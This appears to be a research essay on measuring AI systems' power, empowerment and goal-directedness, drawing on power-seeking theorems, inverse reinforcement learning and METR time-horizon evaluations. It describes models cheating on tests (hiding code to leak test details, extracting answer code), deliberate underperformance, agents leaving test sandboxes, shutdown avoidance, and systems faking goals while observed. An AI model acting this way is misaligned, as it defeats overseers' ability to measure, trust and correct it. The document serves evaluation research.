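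In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the analyst divides outcomes by choosing a family of goals. If "there is a backup" is a single goal covering all three filenames, A scores 1 bit however finely the analyst describes the files. If each filename is a separate goal, A scores 2 bits when the system picks the letter. When chance picks the letter, A scores 1 bit for ζ = 1 and log₂(1 + 3 × (1/3)²) = 0.415 bits for ζ = 2.

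The coverage axiom does little to constrain this choice. A family whose only goal contains every possible state would satisfy it, but everyone would then score 0 bits in every situation. At the other extreme, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a goal, which leads to a formula that is simple to compute. But the formula counts each route as a separate goal in worlds where different routes can lead to the same state. On a large grid, the 16 two-step walks would count as 16 goals, although they end on only nine squares. Heitzig and Potham warn that poor choices about the model's level of detail and the possible goals could lead to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

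With empowerment, the analyst makes the choice by specifying a sensor, which is the part of the future state that counts as the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) writes this as Y = CX, where X is the full state and the matrix C picks out the components that the agent seeks to control. System A has 1 bit of empowerment if the sensor records only whether there is a backup, and 2 bits if it also reads a filename that the system chooses. The person in the hall with four rooms and seven switches would have kept her working doors if the assistant's sensor had ignored the switches.

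Their sensor also includes random noise, which determines how finely it divides outcomes. For a single continuous quantity, their formula reduces to

½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance),

where the signal is the variation that the agent can produce, given a limit on the strength of its actions. With a signal variance of 15 and a noise variance of 1, empowerment is 2 bits. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises it to 2.97 bits, and without noise it would be infinite. An overseer can set the noise to match the smallest difference that matters to anyone.

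Shah and colleagues report that the choice of sensor also affects behaviour. Their simulated flock of 125 agents, each maximising its own empowerment, split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work by other researchers, agents that tried to keep many different future views open to them stayed together and moved the same way. The two studies differed in their objectives and methods as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor.

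In this model, each agent's sensor covers only its own future state. If one agent pushes another, the push counts as noise that lowers the second agent's empowerment and adds nothing directly to the first's. Shah and colleagues say empowerment could in principle also measure influence over others, but leave this to future work. To measure an AI system's power over customers, an overseer would need a sensor that records what happens to the customers' accounts.

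## Whether scores stay valid when goals are unknown or learned

The tables for permission sets A and B list every action and its chances, and most of the scores assume that the system uses those actions as well as possible. A trained model has no such table. Its permissions set an upper limit on what it can do, and training determines how close it gets to that limit. The same training also produces any goals it has. This creates problems for all three senses of "independent of goals".

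A formula can leave out an agent's goals by assuming the best possible way of acting, as POWER and empowerment do, but this also leaves out the agent's limits. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Players trained with DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't leave the first room, while a later algorithm, Go-Explore, probably explores the whole level. A score for the best possible play is the same for both players because they have the same buttons and rooms.

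Turner and colleagues' remedy was to use the best policy the agent knows. An evaluator then has to find out which policies the agent knows. The obvious evidence is its behaviour, but that also depends on its goals. If the agent has produced w1 in each of a thousand runs, it may be unable to produce anything else, or it may be able to produce all four outcomes and prefer w1. An evaluator who doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which from the log.

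The remaining sense of independence requires the score to stay the same when the agent's goals change. This requirement is meaningful for a program that stores its goal separately, since a programmer can change the goal and leave the rest alone. A trained model may not store its goals separately, so changing them may require more training, which can also change its skills.

### Skill and goals come from the same training

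Suppose a designer trains two AI players on the same game. One gets the most reward for reaching a key in the first room, and the other for reaching a sword several rooms away. The second player practises the route to the sword, while the first has little reason to learn it, so they end up with different abilities as well as different goals. When we ask how much power the first player would have if it wanted the sword, we could mean that player with its present skills or the player that training for the sword would have produced.

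An agent can also use its skill to pursue a goal that nobody intended. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game that rewards reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. An evaluator who counted coins would conclude that the agent had lost its ability, although it could still get through the level.

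To find out how well a system would do at goals it has never pursued, an evaluator therefore has to assign it those goals. She can do this by instruction or by further training, and the results may differ. Suppose a system's permissions would let a perfect agent produce any of the four outcomes for certain. These invented figures show how often the system succeeds:

| Assigned goal | After an instruction | After brief extra training |
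|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| w2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| w3 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| w4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.88 |

A perfect agent would score 1. An overseer whose system will only ever receive instructions can use the 0.625 score, but one who fears that someone will retrain it should use 0.88. Extra training can teach new skills as well as bring out existing ones, though, so with enough of it the evaluator would be measuring what the system could become. She should report how much training she used, because the score depends on it.

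Instructions have a different weakness, because a system may follow them without full effort or deliberately underperform. If it deliberately underperforms, a low score doesn't show that it lacks power.

### Whether a model that refuses lacks the ability

Suppose a model has permission to delete a database but has been trained to refuse every request to do so. Turner and Tadepalli's notion of retargetability helps to decide whether it still has the ability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings changes the outcome it produces, and "stubborn" if it picks the same action whatever the settings. A model can be retargetable by some kinds of change but stubborn to others. For example, it may refuse no matter how a customer words the request, yet comply after a few hundred training examples. People who can retrain the model could then use it to delete a database, even though customers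 can't.

An evaluator can also look for the skill in other tasks. If a model that refuses to delete a database removes temporary files correctly and knows the database's commands, it has most of what it needs to delete the database, so its refusal is a propensity and not a lack of ability. A model that never learned the commands would fail even if it stopped refusing. Retraining helps to distinguish the two cases. If a refusing model learns to delete databases much faster than a similar model without the skill, it probably had the skill already.

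The overseer should count the ability in most cases, even if restoring it takes retraining. She could leave it out of a score for what customers can make the model do, but not out of a score for what a thief could do with a stolen copy. A refusal that holds against customers may also fail if the model's own goals change.

### Inferring the goals first

An overseer might instead try to infer the system's goal and then measure its power to achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals by looking for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour. One that gives every state the same reward, for instance, makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

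Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains uncertain for agents that vary their actions. Their agent chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability, and a number λ sets how much it varies. Let π(a | s) be the probability that it takes action a in state s. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

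R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

leads to exactly the observed behaviour. Here v(s) is the value the agent places on being in state s, including all its later rewards. Behaviour doesn't reveal v, so an observer can choose any values for it and calculate a reward function to match.

Suppose a system without a password can fetch it or wait, and a system with the password can keep it or discard it. An observer sees it fetch the password 80 per cent of the time and, once it has the password, keep it 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both of these reward functions fit perfectly:

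| | Fetch | Wait | Keep | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for fetching and keeping | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Rewards for having the password | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

More observation in the same setting cannot separate reward functions that produce the same behaviour. There are four unknown rewards, but the behaviour supplies only one independent probability in each of the two states, so two numbers remain free. One is a constant added to all the rewards, which never affects behaviour, and the other reflects uncertainty about what the system values.

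The two explanations predict different behaviour if someone removes the password file and the system knows that fetching will fail. With the first reward function, the system still tries 80 per cent of the time because it values the attempt. With the second, it has no reason to prefer either action, so it tries half the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards, up to an added constant, if the rewards are the same in both. In this example, removing the file makes the environment different enough to determine the system's rewards.

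This is encouraging for an evaluator who can vary a system's environment, but the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for its rewards, apart from the random variation, that those rewards are the same in both environments, and that the observer knows the agent's discount factor and the value of λ. An evaluator of a trained model usually can't be sure of any of these assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to more general sets of states and actions, and finds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards in states the agent never visits. A new permission may take a system into such states, so the inferred goals may be least reliable when an overseer needs them to decide about access.

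Cao and colleagues also point out that if the two environments are too similar in their effects, small errors in estimating the agent's behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

### Measuring goal-directedness with an unknown utility function

MacDermott and colleagues ask how far a system pursues any goal at all. They take a possible utility function U, work out how an agent would behave if it pursued U with a given degree of competence β, and check how well this predicts the actual behaviour. For a single choice among k actions, their measure is

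G(U) = log₂ k + max over β of E[log₂ π_β(x)],

where π_β(x) is the predicted probability of the action x that the system takes. A random guess would give each action probability 1/k, so the score is the improvement over guessing. (The paper uses natural logarithms, and these figures are in bits.)

In the main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. It would score 1 bit if it always went towards the cheese. Because β adapts to the mouse's competence, an imperfect agent can still count as goal-directed.

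In MacDermott and colleagues' method, an evaluator who doesn't know the utility function tries every function in a chosen class and keeps the highest score. This picks out the single goal that best explains what the system has done, whereas POWER averages over possible goals.

That goal isn't necessarily the right one. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a small windy grid to a target area beside a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's score for its true reward function fell, because more ways of acting would have reached the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if its goal were to reach only those.

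The score also depends on which outcomes the evaluator considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation counts as fully goal-directed towards its own actions. A system that pursues something the evaluator forgot to record may appear aimless. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the result as evidence about goal-directedness and warn that weak evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

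The score also doesn't measure how much power a system has. A system that always takes action 1 scores 1 bit under permission set A and 2 bits under B, because B allows more actions. If it chose at random, it would score zero under either set, though it could still take all the same actions. An overseer might investigate what a system is pursuing because it scored high, but she would still need to measure its power separately.

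### Whether power scores forecast power-seeking

A score could measure ability accurately and still predict behaviour poorly. The case for using power to predict behaviour comes from theorems about which situations an agent would choose under most goals. Turner and colleagues proved these theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work.

Turner and Tadepalli extend that work by dropping the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Suppose Pac-Man can turn left and die at once, or turn right and then reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so twice as many utility functions favour staying alive as favour dying.

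Their theorem generalises this count. Suppose the values in every setting that leads an agent to choose from set X can be rearranged in n ways that lead it to choose from set Y, and all the rearranged settings are different. Then at least n times as many settings favour Y as favour X. The agent doesn't have to be optimal or even have a goal. A rule that picks one of the three endings at random meets the condition, and it keeps Pac-Man alive two times out of three.

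For trained agents, the settings are the rewards used in training. Suppose an algorithm can explore the first few rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where each item gives a different positive reward. The agent it trains will stay in the first room only if the key there is worth more than a sword further on, so if it stays, swapping those two rewards makes it leave. DQN isn't retargetable in this way because it can't find the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will train agents that seek power for most reward functions.

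The forecast depends on whether we count ways of rewarding first moves or ways of rewarding later outcomes. Suppose the player's character in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. Most ways of assigning rewards to its five possible first moves favour one of the other four. But most ways of assigning rewards to later outcomes favour climbing down, because staying alive makes more outcomes available. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that respond to rewards for outcomes as both more useful and more worrying.

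There is also the question of whether counting reward functions tells us anything about the goals that training produces. Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit the agent's training, meaning those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. They consider an agent in a new situation that can accept shutdown or carry on. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice.
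2. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. If it cares enough about later rewards, shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than the reward for any of those states.
3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. Carrying on is now the best choice.
4. The new goal still fits the training, because the swap changes only the rewards for states that never came up there.

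If there are n such states, at least n goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90 per cent of the goals that favour one of the two choices favour carrying on. The value of n depends on the discount factor γ. A state that the agent first reaches on the tenth step and never leaves counts towards n if γ is 0.9, but not if γ is 0.8.

Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on some of their stated assumptions. They assume that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit, although a real training method may favour some goals heavily. They also assume that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Developers who train a system to accept shutdown in varied circumstances are trying to make this assumption false. Finally, they assume that rewards are never negative. An agent that loses a point at every step until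 it stops would have a reason to accept shutdown.

### Objections to the forecasts, and replies

These theorems are attempts to make precise the thesis of instrumental convergence, that certain means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests the thesis by drawing desires at random and asking what a rational agent with those desires would tend to do. He finds some biases, including towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires. But according to Tarsney, Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

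An agent may choose options with more certain results over options that give it more power. Most agents with independent uniform utilities would choose permission set A, where every action has a certain result, even though permission set B has higher POWER.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the theorems and, according to Tarsney, denies that they strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney adds that the theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards, and make substantial assumptions about the choices an agent faces. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that no leading defence establishes one.

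The thesis holds for fewer agents when it is stated more strongly. Suppose a system with permission set A could acquire a further action that produces w3 for certain. If acquiring the action doesn't reduce utility, no agent is worse off for having it. But with independent uniform utilities, only a third of agents would use it, because the others prefer w1 or w2. If acquiring it reduces utility by 0.1, perhaps because the attempt may fail and lead to punishment, only 24 per cent of agents would try.

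Now suppose there are 100 possible outcomes and the same system could acquire the ability to produce any of them. This would benefit 98 per cent of agents, and 79 per cent would still try if it reduced their utility by 0.1. The system starts with a POWER of 2/3 in both cases, so its current score can't explain the difference. The incentive to seek power depends on how much power the system could gain and how much utility it would lose by trying. A system that already has nearly all available power may score very high and have little reason to seek more.

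This supports part of Tarsney's reply to the sceptics. He argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, even though neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might face. He replaces the theorems' sums of rewards with arbitrary utilities over final outcomes, which answers one objection to them. But he doesn't claim to defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk, and he points out that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find that convergence lacks support and don't try to show that it is false.

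Training could still remove the tendency to seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes seriously the possibility that developers could prevent unintended power-seeking fairly easily if they tried, since no one was trying to prevent it when humans evolved. It still expects incentives to seek power to arise by default in systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that training might fail because a system with misaligned goals might behave well while it expects to be penalised for misbehaving, and the rewards it earned would then reinforce those goals.

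If that happened, a system's good record in training would be weak evidence of what it would do with more power. If training does remove the tendency, a system could have a very high score and never seek more power. The overseer can't tell which is the case from the power score alone.

### Updating the weights on goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest updating the weights on a person's possible goals as a compromise between ignoring those goals and relying on a guess about them. Designers could adjust how quickly the weights change and how quickly old evidence fades to make an AI system more like one that simply increases people's power, or more like an assistant that pursues what they want.

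If an overseer did the same when scoring an AI system, her beliefs could reverse the ranking of A and B even though neither permission set had changed. With equal weights on the four outcomes, the average chance of attaining a goal is 0.5 under A and 0.7 under B. Suppose the system's behaviour leads her to assign a probability of 0.9 to its goal being w1, and she divides the rest equally among the other three outcomes. A's score rises to 0.933 and B's stays at 0.7. A scores higher than B whenever the probability she assigns to w1 is above 0.55.

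The formula now includes the system's goals as the overseer understands them. The score changes when the goals change and she notices, and she can't calculate it without evidence about the goals. The score therefore becomes less independent of the goals in all three senses, slightly at first and more as she becomes confident about what they are.

The loss is most serious for outcomes the system seems not to want. Suppose that in w4 the company loses all its data, and the overseer considers adding an action that is certain to produce w4 to permission set A. The new action raises the score by 0.25 with equal weights but by only 0.033 with the revised weights, so permission to destroy all the data appears almost harmless. A system that wanted w4 could produce this result by acting for a while as though it wanted w1.

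More evidence won't always correct the mistake. When two reward functions predict the same behaviour, as in the password example, observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative weights. Beliefs about goals can also become outdated if the goals change. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes suggests that rational agents would tend to keep their goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this.

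An overseer could limit the damage by never letting the weight on a dangerous goal fall below a fixed minimum. She could also keep two scores, one with fixed weights for setting permissions and one with revised weights for predicting the system's behavior. The gap between the scores would show how much she is relying on her beliefs about the system's goals.

### Tests for a valid measure

Researchers could check for these problems first in small systems whose goals and skills they control, where they know the right answer.

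| Change or check | Result for a valid measure of ability | Kind of score likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system's goal but not its skills or permissions | The score stays the same | Success rate in ordinary use |
| Teach it to use a permission it already has | The score rises if the skill affects a listed outcome | Value of the best possible policy |
| Remove a permission it could use but never has | The score falls if the permission made some goal easier to attain | Any score taken only from logs |
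| Assign goals that the evaluator didn't use to estimate the score | The score predicts how well the system does | An average over a few familiar tasks |
| Put more effort into elicitation | The score levels off | A result from a single instruction |

The first check is the hardest to run on a large model, because training that changes the model's goal may also change its skills. An evaluator can compare the model's performance on neutral tasks before and after the training. If that performance has changed too, a difference in the power score doesn't show that the measure depends on goals.

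A measure could pass all five checks and still fail to predict power-seeking. To test its predictions, researchers would have to record how much power each of many systems could gain and what gaining it would require, then observe which systems tried. The sample would need to include systems with similar scores but different training. Otherwise, if the higher-scoring systems had also received training that encouraged power-seeking, the score would appear to predict a tendency that came from the training.

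## What measurements on AI systems have shown

Researchers have tried two ways of measuring what language models can bring about. They have estimated empowerment from records of an agent's behaviour, and they have assigned goals to models and counted how often the models achieved them.

### Estimating empowerment from text

An analyst scoring an agent that browses the web has no table of actions and their chances to work from. The agent also sees its situation only as text, which may describe the same state in many different words. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, present a method for such agents called EELMA, which they first posted in September 2025. It estimates effective empowerment, the information that the agent's actual behaviour carries:

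𝓔 = E[I(aₜ; s* | sₜ)].

Here sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and s* is a state some random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The method works as follows:

1. Run the agent on many tasks and collect what it observed, what it did next, and what it observed some steps later.
2. Use a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a small network shortens to 32 numbers. Descriptions that mean the same thing should get similar numbers.
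3. Train a network to pick the true later observation out of a batch of candidates from other runs, given only the current observation.
4. Train it to do the same when it also receives the action.
5. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the differences.

Success at this kind of picking sets a lower bound on the mutual information between what the network receives and the later observation. With enough training, the difference in step 5 approximates

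log [P(later observation | current observation, action) / P(later observation | current observation)].

A system with permission set B would score 0.643 bits if it used its four actions equally often, but zero if it always took the same one. The score therefore depends on what the system tends to do as well as on what it could do.

Song and colleagues assign varied goals to draw out varied behaviour. The estimator isn't given those goals, but the choice of goals still affects the score. Varying the goals can also make harmless actions look influential. Suppose an agent always scrolls down first when its task is to find a price, and scrolls up first when its task is to write a post. The scroll direction doesn't affect which pages the agent visits later, but it reveals the goal, and the goal predicts those pages, so the estimator would count the scroll as influence.

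Song and colleagues checked the method on two games small enough to work out the answer by counting. In one, an agent moves around a grid with boxes in the way. In the other, it solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA's estimates ranked the states of each game much as counting did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Counting fails when the wording of the observations varies, because it treats each new wording as a new state. With varied wording, counting's typical error in the grid game was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. EELMA did worse on the puzzle, according to an appendix. The true average there was 0.295 bits, and rewording reduced EELMA's estimate from 0.223 to 0.025.

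### Empowerment and task success

Song and colleagues then compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. They tested four models on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, and three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer service simulation.

| Environment | Relation between empowerment and discounted reward |
|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
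| WebArena: shopping | Flat |
| WebArena: all 16 pairs of model and site | Correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Both rise with model size |
| τ-bench: retail | Smaller models have more empowerment but do no better |

The high correlations are based on only four models on each site, and the correlation across all the sites together is modest. It is still higher than the 0.16 that Song and colleagues got from the best of the simpler measures they tried, which was based on how varied the agent's states were.

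Using discounted reward also affects empowerment estimates, because it gives less weight to success that takes more steps. On the copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, but GPT-4o's empowerment was nearly twice as high, at 0.71 bits against 0.39. GPT-4o needed fewer steps when it succeeded. An overseer who cared only about how many tasks each model eventually completed would have no reason to rate GPT-4o so far above o3.

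In the retail test, every model failed at least 93 per cent of the time. The smaller models made up invalid commands, and EELMA counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence. Song and colleagues suggest that on the shopping site the models could reach the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices.

Agents with the same permissions got different empowerment scores depending on how they worked. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment in the grid game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. When agents could see their previous three steps, empowerment in the puzzle rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. A measure of the best possible play would not detect either change.

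In another experiment, agents had to find a username and password before they could use the shop's administration site. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did. EELMA's average empowerment estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) Song and colleagues present this as a way to detect power-seeking, but the tasks required the agents to log in, and the paper's standard instructions for web agents give the address of the password page. The experiment shows that EELMA can pick out a step that opens up new options, which would be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the agent was seeking power.

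### When other agents also act

These agents worked alone, but an agent's power can depend on what others are doing. Shah and colleagues studied this in April 2026 with simulated physical systems instead of language models. Interference from other agents adds to the noise in an agent's sensor, so for a single continuous quantity its empowerment is

½ log₂(1 + signal variance/(noise variance + interference variance)).

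In the earlier example, a signal variance of 15 and a noise variance of 1 gave an agent 2 bits. If another agent's actions add an interference variance of 4, the first agent has only 1 bit, although its own options haven't changed. Because each agent's best mixture of actions depends on what the others do, the calculation adjusts each agent's mixture in turn until no agent can gain by changing its own.

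Shah and colleagues studied two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled the motor at its own pendulum's hinge and maximised its own empowerment, while the researchers varied the strength of the motors. When one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to hold its own pendulum upright and use the tendon to restrain the other. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent in an unequal pair.

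They then had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The agent receiving help could stand its pendulum upright with a much weaker motor, including in cases where it couldn't have done so alone. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, the empowerment of a single leader also rose when all the others worked to increase it.

Testing an AI system on its own could therefore give a score that is too high or too low, because other systems may get in its way once it is in use, or help it do things it never managed in the test. The pendulum results don't show how large these effects would be for language models. An overseer would have to repeat the test with other systems present, including some that cooperate with the one she is scoring.

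### Time horizons and cheating

Most capability tests assign an AI system a goal and measure its success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

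In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

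METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

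The estimate is 11.3 or 270 hours depending on whether cheating counts as one of the model's options. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a company that wants to know what work a model can do within the rules. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low even for this purpose. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids assuming that the model would have failed without it, but this left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

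Counting the runs as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. The result shows that the model could get round the restrictions of a test, which matters to an overseer because her own systems may have similar weaknesses. It doesn't show that the model could write a program that would take a person 270 hours. The overseer would learn more from separate scores for what the model can do within the rules and what it can obtain by any means.

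Cheating is also a propensity, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Training that made a model less inclined to cheat might therefore change its time horizon, even if its skills and permissions stayed the same. The time horizon would then fail the requirement that a measure of ability should not change when only the system's goals do.

### Intended and actual options

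Song and colleagues had a similar problem with their copy of Reddit. In 43 of 106 runs, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. They conclude that this artificially inflated its empowerment, because the visits didn't help with the tasks. That may be right for a measure of skill at those tasks, but an overseer would want a measure of power to include access to the open internet. EELMA could register this access because it used records of what the model did, while a calculation based on the intended options would have left it out.

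In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached systems outside their intended test environment, so a power score computed from the options they were meant to have would have been too low.

Evaluators can also lower a model's score by taking away a means it would normally have. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. It estimates that Astra's time horizon under this restriction is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the figures are not directly comparable. An overseer who can't enforce the same restriction when the model is in use should not rely on the lower score.

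### How much time horizons depend on the tasks

Changing the tasks can change a model's score a great deal, even when the model stays the same. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

Equal increases in a time horizon may not represent equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In this analysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,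 although both are tenfold increases.

Estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Time horizons may therefore be better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can do.

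These tasks may also not resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them. He reports that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

METR published its latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical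 arguments. A measure based only on automatically marked tasks would have missed these weaknesses.

### An estimate with eight goals

An evaluator could use success rates to estimate the index of individual power that Heitzig and Potham derived from their axioms. The following example is an illustration with invented figures, not an established test. Suppose she assigns a system eight goals, tests it ten times on each from the same starting point, and observes success rates of 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. Without discounting, the index is

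- for ζ = 1: log₂(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1) = log₂ 3.9 ≈ 1.96 bits
- for ζ = 2: log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01) = log₂ 3.13 ≈ 1.65 bits.

A system that always attained all eight goals would score 3 bits.

With ten runs per goal, the standard error at ζ = 1 is about 0.10 bits, so a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 1.75 to 2.15. But the usual formula treats the two goals with no successes as certain failures, even though a system that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The evaluator would need 299 runs without a success to rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out low success rates matters most when a single success would be a disaster.

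At ζ = 2, chance variation also tends to raise the score, because squaring exaggerates a lucky result more than it reduces an unlucky one. Correcting the sum for this lowers the estimate from 1.65 bits to 1.61.

The evaluator's choice of goals has a larger effect. If she added three minor variations of the first goal that the system always attained, the score at ζ = 1 would rise from 1.96 bits to 2.79. Removing the two goals that the system never attained would leave the index unchanged but raise the average success rate from 0.49 to 0.65. The evaluator should therefore choose the goals before seeing the results and publish the success rate for each one.

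Weak elicitation could also make the score too low. Suppose better instructions raised the two success rates of 0.5 to 0.9, and the rate of 0.1 to 0.6. The index would rise to 2.38 bits at ζ = 1 and 2.20 bits at ζ = 2. The increase at ζ = 1 would be about four times the standard error, and repeating the original test would not have revealed it. A system could produce the same gap by deliberately underperforming.

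The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs in which the system breaks a rule. Suppose the system attained the seventh goal in eight of the ten runs by getting around a restriction, and she recorded those runs as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the score at ζ = 1 from 1.96 bits to 2.23. The lower score describes the system's power if the restriction holds. An overseer who isn't sure the restriction will hold should use the higher score.
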